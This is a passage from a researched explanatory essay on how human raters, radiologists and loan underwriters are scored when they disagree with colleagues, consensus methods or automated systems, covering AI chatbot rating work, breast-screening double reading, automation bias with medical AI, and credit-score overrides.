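Dawid and Skene's method fails in the same way as majority voting when the other raters all miss the same errors. Suppose the four typical raters never notice errors in drug doses, perhaps because they all rely on the same misleading web page. The expert's correct flags on those answers then get no more support from the other raters than false flags would. The method lowers its estimate of the expert's accuracy and gives the other four more weight, because it assumes that raters who agree reached their answers independently. No calculation based on agreement alone can fix this. The vendor needs outside evidence, such as test questions about drug doses whose answers a pharmacist has confirmed.

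The basic method also uses the same two rates for a rater on every subject. A pharmacist who is excellent on doses and ordinary on contract law gets an average that understates their skill on doses and overstates it on contract law.

### What disagreement contains

The example assumes a definite error, but many rating tasks have no single right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked people whether one sentence followed from another. Disagreements often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied the amount of context. A vendor that scored those raters on consensus would penalise some of them for interpretations that many other people share. The former Outlier worker similarly complained that the company liked to call subjective projects objective.

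Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement can reveal an ambiguous item or an unclear category, as well as a poor rater. They also called the belief that experts annotate better one of the field's "myths", so a vendor should test whether someone is skilled at the task before giving their dissent extra weight.

Combining ratings does help when there is a right answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, 475 people checked sentences from Google's chatbot for factual accuracy. The majority verdict, based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual ratings.

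If five raters each had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, independently of one another, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Even the higher majority figure that the study's appendix gives for the same experiment, 84.7%, is well below that. Some sentences were probably hard for nearly everyone, and extra votes on those mostly repeat the same mistake.

The gain from majority voting justifies using the majority's verdict as the label, but it doesn't justify lowering the score of anyone who voted the other way. A vendor can collect five ratings, keep the majority's answer for routine items, and send some of the split votes to a specialist without penalising anyone. In the five-rater example, 96% of the errors get at least one flag. Sending every flagged answer for a second look would catch nearly all the errors if the specialist were reliable, but it would also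 mean rechecking about 10% of the sound answers.

The Guardian reported in 2025 that GlobalLogic raters who had scored an answer differently met to try to agree on one rating. Such a meeting can keep the expert's flag from being dismissed, because a rater who missed a wrong date will usually accept the correction when a colleague shows the source. It can also reward whoever argues longest, as the audits did at Facebook's contractors. An organisation could find out which happens by recording each rating before the meeting and checking later who was right.

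### Minutes per answer at Google's contractors

Ed Stackhouse rated Google products for ten years and worked for Appen. In May 2023 he wrote to Congress that the speed at which raters had to review content could make Google's chatbot, then called Bard, "faulty" and "dangerous". In a later statement, published by the Alphabet Workers Union as *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023), he said raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify. An automated system could lock slow raters out of paid work for days or weeks. Raters could release a task that allowed too little time, but releasing too many could also lock them out. Raters who wanted to keep working therefore had to submit many ratings without properly checking the answers.

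The Bloomberg article *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) supports part of this. It describes documents that show deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Google disputed that an AI system flagged workers for exceeding time targets, and said Appen handled all performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg.

Google also said that some workers worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation, and that ratings did not directly affect its models' output. The instructions partly support the first point. Raters judging helpfulness were supposed to look for misleading content using their own knowledge or a quick web search, but did not need to do a rigorous fact check. One sample answer gave the wrong year for a Michael Jackson film, which the instructions classed as a minor error. Three minutes may be enough for that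 task, but it is harder to defend for another example in the instructions, about evidence for the right dose of a blood pressure drug.

Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five other raters in June 2023, citing business conditions, shortly after several emails had offered bonuses for longer hours. The six complained to the US labour board that Appen had fired them for organising, because of the letter to Congress. Appen reinstated them before the end of the month, and Stackhouse said they received back pay. The workers attributed their dismissal to the public complaint about working conditions, including time limits, so the case doesn't show that Appen fired raters for being slow. Google ended its whole contract with Appen in March 2024 (International Business Times, *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development*), which affected raters regardless of their speed.

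Time limits remained a common complaint two years later. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the 69% whose jobs set an "average estimated time" per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third frequently skipped or escalated tasks each week for this reason. Only 14% of all respondents found the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear. The survey recruited through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers were probably more likely to answer, and the percentages may not hold for raters in general.

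A worker who rated Google's AI for GlobalLogic through a staffing firm, Digitive, described fact-checking all day with five minutes per task and close monitoring of handle time. Another Digitive worker recalled that the man in charge of Google rating projects told staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project. That reason for speed has little to do with how long a check takes. If GlobalLogic had lost the contract to a faster competitor, its careful raters would have lost their work too.

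A rater at Telus believed the company paid only for a task's estimated time, however long the task took, and described getting five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. If the rater is right, someone paid $14 an hour who spends ten minutes on a task estimated at five effectively earns $7 an hour. Like Safelite's slower installers, careful raters would have a financial reason to speed up or find other work, even if no manager dismissed them.

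Nobody has published data linking raters' departures to how often they caught errors. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people were "randomly let go" whether they did a good or bad job. If layoffs were random, good error-finders would be no more likely to go than anyone else, but whatever the laid-off workers had learned would be lost.

### Paying raters for accuracy

Jain and colleagues tested whether money would make raters more accurate. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and offered some of them a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. A separate group trained in fact-checking set the reference answers by majority vote, with three people judging each sentence. In effect, the bonus rewarded raters for agreeing with a better-qualified panel whose answers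 they could not see.

The researchers measured the effect on 280 sentences about which Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker was least sure.

| Raters working without AI help | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| All 280 sentences | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Sentences the AI got wrong | 61.4% | 67.1% |

The overall difference was small enough to be chance. The gain on sentences the AI got wrong was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). These raters did not see the AI's verdict, so the gain cannot come from resisting a bad recommendation. The sentences were also harder for people, and the researchers suggest the bonus helped on harder examples. The bonus also made raters slower. These sentences matter most to an employer who wants people to catch AI errors, but this was one of several comparisons, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

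The bonus rule may have weakened the incentive. A rater who is right 69% of the time has about a 40% chance of reaching 80% accuracy after six ratings, but only about a 9% chance after 36, roughly the average number in the experiments run alongside this one. Most raters with ordinary ability and a normal workload would therefore have missed the bonus whether or not they tried harder. Paying for each correct rating or lowering the threshold might have had more effect.

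The bonus also didn't stop raters from trusting the AI too much. With or without it, raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Showing only the search results and selected quotations avoided this. In the experiments without a bonus, this version also raised accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%.

Raters improved much more between the study's first and last rounds, with individual accuracy without AI help rising from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. The researchers attribute this to practice on their own and other teams' fact-checking tasks, although better raters may also have been more likely to return. Average output fell from 25 ratings an hour to 13, partly because most of the later experiments included AI help, which slows people down. A vendor enforcing the first round's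 pace as a target would have rated the later, more accurate group as much less productive.

Vendors can benefit from raters' practice only if the raters stay. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, the median worker had been with their current employer for one year, and only 21% had stayed for more than three years.

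## Radiologists: double reading, reading speed and peer review

In breast screening programmes in several countries, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and the case gets another look if either sees something suspicious. By contrast, an annotation vendor that takes a majority vote usually overrules a rater who is the only one to notice an error. Biopsies and cancers that appear over the next two years later show which radiologist was right, so researchers can compare disagreement with errors actually caught. Double reading began with people checking each other's work, but some hospitals now use AI as an additional reader.

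### A flag from one reader

BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years. Two radiologists independently give each breast a score from 1, for normal, to 5, for high suspicion of cancer. If both give a 1, the woman gets the all-clear. If either gives a 2 or higher, the two discuss the images and either recall her for more tests or dismiss the suspicion. They consult a third radiologist if they can't agree.

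Other programmes settle disagreements differently. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports that in Australia a third, highly experienced radiologist arbitrates. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* examined Dutch screening in which the two radiologists discussed the case but referred the woman if either still thought it necessary. Either radiologist could therefore secure a referral alone, whereas in Norway and Australia that requires someone else's support. European guidelines suggest consensus or arbitration but do not specify whether the two readings should be independent, although a radiologist who knows that a colleague found nothing may look less carefully.

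A second reading of a mammogram changes a woman's care only when it differs from the first, so any benefit from the extra work comes from the disagreements. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 Norwegian women from one screening to the next. The table rearranges the study's counts.

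| Radiologists who gave a 2 or higher | Women | Recalled | Cancers found after recall | Not recalled | Cancers among those not recalled, up to and including the next screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 437,096 | 0 | – | 437,096 | 2,385 (0.55%) |
| One | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 | 27,008 | 340 (1.26%) |
| Both | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 | 3,234 | 54 (1.67%) |

Of the 3,024 cancers that screening found, 697 (23%) had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists. If first and second readers each accounted for half of those 697, one reader alone would have flagged about 2,676 cancers, so the second reading added about 13%. The cancers flagged by only one radiologist were often early. Their median diameter was 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for those both radiologists flagged, and fewer had spread to the lymph nodes (16% against 24%).

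An agreement rate would count each of the 697 cases against both readers, the one who found the cancer and the one who missed it. Measuring how often a reader's flags turned out to be right would not make the finder look good either. About 98% of lone flags did not lead to a cancer diagnosis at the time, so a manager could easily conclude that someone who often flags alone is just nervous.

The consensus discussions dismissed three-quarters of the cases that only one radiologist had flagged. Of the 27,008 women whose flags were dismissed, 97 had cancer diagnosed before their next screening and 243 at that screening. If they had developed cancer at the same rate as women whom both radiologists had cleared, about 147 would have been diagnosed, roughly 190 fewer than the actual 340. Some of the extra cancers were probably ones that one radiologist had seen and the discussion had dismissed. Others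 may have grown in a different spot, since an earlier Norwegian review found that only 43% of the cancers appearing between screenings after a false alarm matched the original finding. Even if all 340 had been visible when the flags were dismissed, the programme would have had to recall 79 women to find each one. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest inviting women with dismissed flags back after one year instead of two.

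In some programmes, fewer cancers are flagged by only one reader. In London, Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013) found in *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* that the two readers differed on 57 of 670 cancers, or 8.5%. The second reader found 69% of those 57. This imbalance could arise if second readers are more experienced, or if they know the first reader's verdict and so rarely miss a cancer the first reader flagged.

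### Scoring a screening reader

A programme can count the cancers a radiologist detects per 1,000 women and the share of women the radiologist recalls. Like catch rates and false overrides, these two numbers are useful only together. In the Norwegian data, the programme found one cancer for every 4.7 recalls when both radiologists had flagged the woman, and one for every 12.6 when only one had. Recalling only the women both had flagged would have spared 8,113 women a false alarm but missed 697 cancers, at least at that screening. That would be worthwhile only if a missed cancer did less than about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm.

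The mix of women also affects recall rates. Norway recalled 7.0% of women at their first screening but 2.3% at later ones, partly because radiologists have no earlier mammogram to compare with the first. At these rates, a radiologist for whom half the mammograms are first screenings would recall about 4.7% of women, and a colleague for whom a fifth are would recall about 3.2%, even if they read identically.

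Chance also affects how many cancers a radiologist catches in a year. The typical Norwegian radiologist read about 3,000 mammograms a year, which would include about 19 cancers that screening finds. Someone who catches 90% of them would flag about 17, and someone who catches 80% would flag about 15, so a programme would need several years of data to tell the two apart. It would also have to review cancers that appeared between screenings to separate those the radiologist missed from those that developed after the mammogram. Reviewers who look back at the earlier images can see something in 20–25% of these cases, but they already know that the woman had cancer.

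A test set gives results sooner because radiologists read old mammograms whose outcomes the organisers already know. Everyone can also read the same ones. Test sets usually contain far more cancers than ordinary work, and misses rise as cancers become rarer, according to the Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe in Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

### Hurried radiologists and fast ones

*Radiology reporting* observes that fast reporting has become a measure of a radiology department's performance, often without reference to the quality of its reports. In a 2015 pilot experiment, five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at normal speed and at a faster speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (27%) at the faster speed.

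The difference was statistically significant across the 120 readings (p = 0.032), but they came from only five radiologists, four of whom did worse when hurried. If each radiologist were equally likely to do better or worse when hurried, at least four out of five would do worse 19% of the time by chance. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that Muroff and Berlin, who reviewed the research on reading speed, warned against generalising from such small studies.

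Larger studies mostly compare radiologists who chose their own pace. *Computed tomographic colonography* analysed 4,862 CT scans of the colon, which radiologists search for polyps. Radiologists who spent longer on the scans they called normal found slightly more polyps. Each 16% increase in time was associated with a 1% increase in the detection rate. The share of their findings that proved correct was not clearly related to time, so the slower radiologists were not simply more suspicious. The gain is so small that a faster radiologist would find more polyps per hour, which matters if patients are waiting.

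Comparing times for different scans can give the opposite impression. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes a study of brain and spine imaging in which radiologists spent longer on the scans they got wrong. Difficult scans probably take more time and cause more mistakes. The same study found more errors on shifts with more scans, which fits the pilot experiment better, although busy shifts may differ in other ways. In a two-year study at a London teaching hospital, speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020).

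Differences between individual radiologists can be much larger than differences between working conditions. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* examined 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists. Reviewers corrected 25% of the reports from day shifts and 22% of those from night shifts, a difference that could be due to chance. On day shifts, they corrected 13% of one radiologist's reports and 61% of another's. A department-wide average would hide this variation. However, a correction isn't always an error, because a reviewer may just prefer other wording.

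The evidence suggests that pushing radiologists to read faster than usual causes some misses, but that their normal pace is a poor predictor of the share of abnormalities they catch. A department that dismissed its slowest readers might therefore miss few additional cancers, but it could miss many if it made the remaining radiologists hurry.

### RADPEER and peer learning

Outside screening, two radiologists seldom read the same scan, so departments check quality by reviewing reports afterwards. The American College of Radiology (ACR) requires every facility it accredits to run a quality programme for its physicians. One option is scored peer review, in which a second doctor assesses a random selection of each physician's reports and the facility compiles statistics comparing the physicians.

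ACR also sells a system for this, described in its *RADPEER*. A radiologist who opens a new scan will often look at an older one of the same area. If they form an opinion of a colleague's report on the older scan, they can score it on a standard scale. This takes no extra reading, but the second reading is not independent, because the reviewer knows what the colleague concluded and can sometimes tell from the new scan whether it was right.

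RADPEER and similar systems record few serious disagreements, but radiologists in blinded studies have disagreed on 30% of cases or more, according to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*. Some researchers attribute the gap to radiologists' reluctance to criticise colleagues. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the studies also used more abnormal scans, and most disagreements are about an abnormality that one person missed. If two radiologists disagreed on 30% of abnormal scans and never on normal ones, they would disagree on 30% of cases in a study that used only abnormal scans, but on just 3% in a department where one scan in ten is abnormal.

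*Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* concludes that scored peer review leads to under-reporting of errors, is not valued by radiologists, and very rarely identifies a poor performer. Departments reported more errors after they stopped scoring individuals. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, a radiologist who led the change in ACR's accreditation rules, said in ACR Bulletin's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation* that after nearly 20 years, scored review had not been shown to meaningfully improve radiologists' performance or to validly measure it.

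In 2021 ACR began accepting *peer learning* as an alternative. Radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including mistakes and "great calls", and discuss them together. In the abdominal imaging department that *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes, radiologists submit most cases through the dictation software they already use, and a committee reviews the submissions every month. ACR requires a facility to keep everything from these discussions out of individual performance evaluations. The facility can set targets for participation, but not for the number of mistakes radiologists make.

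This removes much of the reason to hide a colleague's error or one's own. The extra reports don't necessarily measure how much radiologists hid before, because a minimum number of submissions would raise the count by itself.

Peer learning also gives up the ability to compare radiologists. Radiologists choose which cases to submit, so the department can't use those cases to calculate what share of a radiologist's reports were wrong, or whether it is making fewer errors than last year. A dangerous radiologist could attend every meeting and meet every target, so the department needs other ways to identify dangerous radiologists and to recognise those who catch errors everyone else misses.

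Scored review may not have provided much of this either. In *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (2024), Äijö, Elgort and colleagues say that accurate and reliable error rates for individual radiologists have been hard to produce. Several of these researchers worked for Covera Health, a company with an interest in better measurement. ACR announced that RADPEER QI, planned for summer 2026, would replace RADPEER and combine scored review with peer learning in one program. Radiologists may be less frank in peer learning discussions if they suspect that the scores and the cases discussed end up in the same file.

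### AI triage in Swedish breast screening

Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, most of it spent on healthy women. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need two readers. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the main results of the trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

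The most important measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse.

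Earlier MASAI results showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less screen-reading work, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If the work saved consists of second readings, roughly 88% of the women had only one human reader, so the Swedish trial removed most of the opportunities for two radiologists to disagree. It still found at least as many cancers. This is good evidence that an organisation can safely save reviewers' time when it chooses well which cases need less of it, but not that the same radiologists could have read everything twice as fast.

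### When the AI is wrong

MASAI measured a whole screening system, including the cases where the AI helped, while other experiments look at the cases where AI misleads readers. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

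Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 80% of mammograms when a suggestion presented as coming from an AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of the drop may reflect harder images, since the right and wrong suggestions accompanied different mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system.

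In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and read them again six weeks later with a real AI product. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers unaided and 39% with the AI.

The readers did not always follow the AI. On 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, they gave the correct all-clear more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%). The AI's missed cancers misled them more than its false alarms did. Eye-tracking suggests one reason, as they fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cancers the AI had missed, at 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. Median reading time also rose with the number of prompts, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect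 AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A reader under a speed target would therefore have a reason to skip some prompts.

The worst of these changes was on the cancers the AI missed, where the typical reader's agreement with the AI rose from about 29% to 61%. An agreement score would have counted this as an improvement.

Nearly a quarter of the mammograms in this test were of cancers that the AI had missed. Screening readers would see far fewer such cases, so the overall harm in practice would be much smaller. AI can also improve reading overall. The Radiological Society of North America reported another eye-tracking study, in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate and spent longer looking at the actual lesions. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm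 reads too?*, recommends that radiologists form their own reading before opening the AI's and write a one-line note each time the two differ.

### Fewer rejected alerts

Radiologists in one American hospital system came to reject the clots reported by its AI less often. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, taken before and after the hospitals introduced an AI detector. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in the first year and 12% by the second. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed 2–3% of the time throughout.

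The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which, and add that institutional incentives to agree with the AI may have contributed. Turnover is another possible explanation. Radiologists appear in the data for an average of only 1.7 years, so the people rejecting 12% of alerts were partly different from those who had rejected 30%. If those who rejected more alerts left sooner, the average would fall even if no individual radiologist's rejection rate changed.

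There was no obvious harm after the AI was introduced. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in about 10% of scans both before and after, and patients' death rates hardly changed, though a few missed clots would barely affect those rates. The average number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the time from ordering a scan to the diagnosis stayed at a little over three and a half hours. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show whether radiologists read faster.

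Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect. In 54% of these later scans, both a radiologist and the AI found no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably false overrides, but in other cases treatment may have cleared the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan, so these results may not apply to the rest.

### What mock jurors thought

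A radiologist can have good reason to agree with AI even if no employer keeps score. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist whom a patient's side was suing over a missed abnormality. One version of the case involved bleeding in the brain and another involved cancer. The table shows the share who sided against the radiologist, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

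| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that 50% of its alerts are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist and the AI both missed a finding, the share of people who sided against the radiologist was no higher than when there was no AI. When the radiologist contradicted a correct alert, that share rose by 17 percentage points in one case and 14 in the other. Information about the AI's false alarms eliminated this increase in the brain bleed case but only reduced it in the cancer case.

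In every version, the radiologist had missed something real. Jurors never saw a radiologist rightly reject a false alert, because such a case would not reach a court. They also never saw one follow a false alert and put a patient through needless tests. A radiologist who wanted only to avoid lawsuits would accept nearly every alert. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said of AI that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients and the health system pay for the extra tests that result.

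A hospital can reduce this pressure by having radiologists read scans both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Reading twice takes more time, so a radiologist scored on speed would get a worse score.

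### Could hospitals score agreement with AI?

Hospitals that use these systems can already calculate how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues did so by matching the AI vendor's records to signed reports. The records also show whether a radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alert and how long they took to respond. A manager who wanted to use such figures to evaluate, pay or dismiss radiologists would need very little new data, though none of this establishes that any hospital does so.

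The resulting score would be a poor guide to which radiologists check carefully. The AI reported a clot in 10.7% of scans, and radiologists overruled its negative findings in just under 2% of cases. At those rates, a radiologist who rejected half of the AI's positive findings would still agree with it on about 93% of scans, compared with 98% for one who accepted all of them.

Looking only at positive findings would make the difference clearer but leave few cases to judge by. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, or about seven positive findings a year. A radiologist who rejects 16% of positive findings on average would reject none in about 30% of years and three or more in about 9%.

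The same agreement rate can also result from opposite habits. Radiologists who looked at the AI's image for 8% of alerts agreed with its positive findings 81% of the time, as did those who looked at it for 45%. The first group seems to have largely ignored the AI, while the second may have examined its findings and rejected some. Agreement was highest, at 91%, among radiologists who looked at the image for about a quarter of alerts.

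## Loan underwriters: limits on overrides and pay by volume

Later tests usually show which of two radiologists was right about a mammogram, but a lender learns whether an underwriter was right to disagree with a credit score only if it makes the loan. Even so, one American bank regulator advised banks for almost thirty years to limit and track such disagreements, until it withdrew the advice in April 2026.

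### Approving below the cut-off, refusing above it

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The lender chooses a *cut-off*, lends to people who score at or above it, and refuses the rest. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of an American regulator's manual for examining credit card lenders, describes this choice as balancing the revenue from more approvals against the cost of more bad loans. Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender $400 and a default costs it $3,600. The lender breaks even if 10% of borrowers default, so it should set the cut-off at the score where it expects 10% to default.

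The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024) defines a *low-side override* as approving an applicant who fails the scoring system's criteria, and a *high-side override* as refusing one the system would have approved. At most large retail lenders, software approves high scores and rejects low ones, and underwriters review only the borderline cases, according to *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

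| Score | Underwriter's decision | What the bank learns later |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | Approve | Whether the borrower defaults |
| Above the cut-off | Refuse (high-side override) | Nothing |
| Below the cut-off | Approve (low-side override) | Whether the borrower defaults |
| Below the cut-off | Refuse | Nothing |

If an underwriter approves an applicant below the cut-off who later defaults, the bad loan is recorded under the underwriter's name. No report shows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the underwriter gets no credit for a correct refusal and no blame for a mistaken one. Underwriters worried about their record therefore have a reason to refuse doubtful applicants.

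Even the visible results are easy to misread. Suppose underwriters approve 100 applicants below the cut-off and 8 default. The underwriters chose well if 14% of all applicants with such scores would default, even though they look reckless when compared with a 3% default rate on the bank's ordinary loans. At the figures above, their 100 loans earn the bank $8,000, while loans to 100 typical applicants with the same scores would have lost it $16,000.

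The bank can't do this calculation for high-side overrides, because its records don't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose underwriters refuse 300 applicants who scored above the cut-off. The refusals saved the bank $120,000 if 20% of those people would have defaulted, but if only 5% would have, they cost it $60,000 and turned away 285 people who would have repaid.

People who build credit models have the same difficulty. They typically start with at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, and have to assume how the rejected applicants would have behaved. The FDIC says that lending to such people just to improve the model would be too expensive and could do harm. Low-side overrides provide a little of the missing evidence, but only about applicants whom underwriters considered promising. A bank that forbids these overrides learns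 less about whether its cut-off is right.

### What regulators expected of lenders

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) set out how national banks should measure overrides. The high-side rate is the share of applicants scoring above the cut-off who were refused. The low-side rate is the share of applicants scoring below the cut-off who were approved. Banks were to write a policy on maximum override rates, track overrides by reason, and phase out any type of override that did not prove effective.

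The bulletin distinguished three types of override by their reasons. A policy override follows a special rule the bank has made for certain applications. An informational override is based on something not included in the model, such as large deposits at the same bank. An intuitive override is based on "gut feeling". If informational overrides perform well, the model may be missing a useful factor, and the bulletin asked banks to check for this.

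The OCC set no maximum override rate, because a reasonable rate depended on the product and on how heavily the bank relied on its model. Bankers still came to believe there was a maximum. An undated answer on the trade site BankersOnline says the "word on the street" was that examiners used a 10% guideline, but that it was not in the written procedures.

A bank could also change its override rate by changing what it counted. Some banks let underwriters decide cases within a band of scores, such as 190 to 210, and left those cases out of their override figures. Suppose 3,000 people score below 190 and underwriters approve 60 of them, while 1,000 score inside the band and underwriters approve 600. If the bank leaves out the band, its low-side override rate is 2%. The OCC wanted banks to use the top of the band as the cut-off, which would make the rate 16.5% for the same decisions.

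The FDIC's manual, whose text dates from 2007, warns that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". It tells examiners to check the number and type of overrides, whether managers review them, and how they affect asset quality (how well the bank's loans perform). Wrongly refusing a good applicant doesn't affect asset quality, because the bank never makes the loan.

Both regulators were concerned with a bank's total overrides, and neither document tells banks to score individual underwriters. But a manager who has to keep the total under a ceiling has a reason to press the underwriters who override most to override less.

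On 17 April 2026 the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 bulletin and the main 2011 guidance on models. The replacement, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, sets no limit on overrides and does not call for banks to track them. Its text, published in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, says that feedback from a model's users can improve it. It also recommends "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. The recommendation concerns specialists who assess whole models, but an underwriter who keeps finding the same fault would also need some standing to get it fixed.

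The 2026 guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI, about which the agencies planned to request information. The guidance therefore offers no advice on how many overrides to expect when underwriters check credit assessments written by a language model.

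### Why a lender might want few overrides

Discretion can lead to discrimination. An underwriter might accept a vague explanation for missed payments from a white applicant and reject the same explanation from a Black applicant with the same score. This would be *disparate treatment*, or treating people differently because of a characteristic the law protects. The OCC reasoned in 1997 that if a bank relies on scores alone, two applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so giving them different answers is not disparate treatment. Once the bank allows overrides, it has to show that it uses them evenly. OCC examiners would compare people approved through an override with refused applicants from a protected group who had scored about as well.

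A model can also reject one group far more often than another without using race or sex directly. Until 21 July 2026, the federal Regulation B recognised claims of *disparate impact* against neutral practices that had such effects without adequate justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed these claims from the rule. Fair-housing groups and others have sued, and the two sides will file arguments until January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). KPMG notes that the ban on disparate treatment remains.

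National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) says the rule shifts lenders' legal risk from statistical outcomes to how they make and document decisions. The rule makes it harder to challenge a neutral model whose results differ between groups, but lenders can still break the rule by overriding the model unevenly. They therefore have more legal reason than before to let the model decide, whether or not it is fairer than their staff.

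Staff may also be worse at the job than an algorithm. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending that compared human underwriters with an algorithm. An earlier version (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) gives the sample as 140,000 randomly assigned applications. Without random assignment, a lender would tend to give people the harder cases, which would make them look worse than they are.

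Loans that the algorithm underwrote earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often than loans that humans underwrote. The default figure is relative, so if 1,000 human-underwritten loans produced 100 defaults, 1,000 from the algorithm would produce about 93. The algorithm's loans also carried higher interest rates, so part of the extra profit may have come from charging borrowers more.

People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people did much worse, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable. This counts against the usual arrangement, in which software handles the easy applications and people handle the hard ones.

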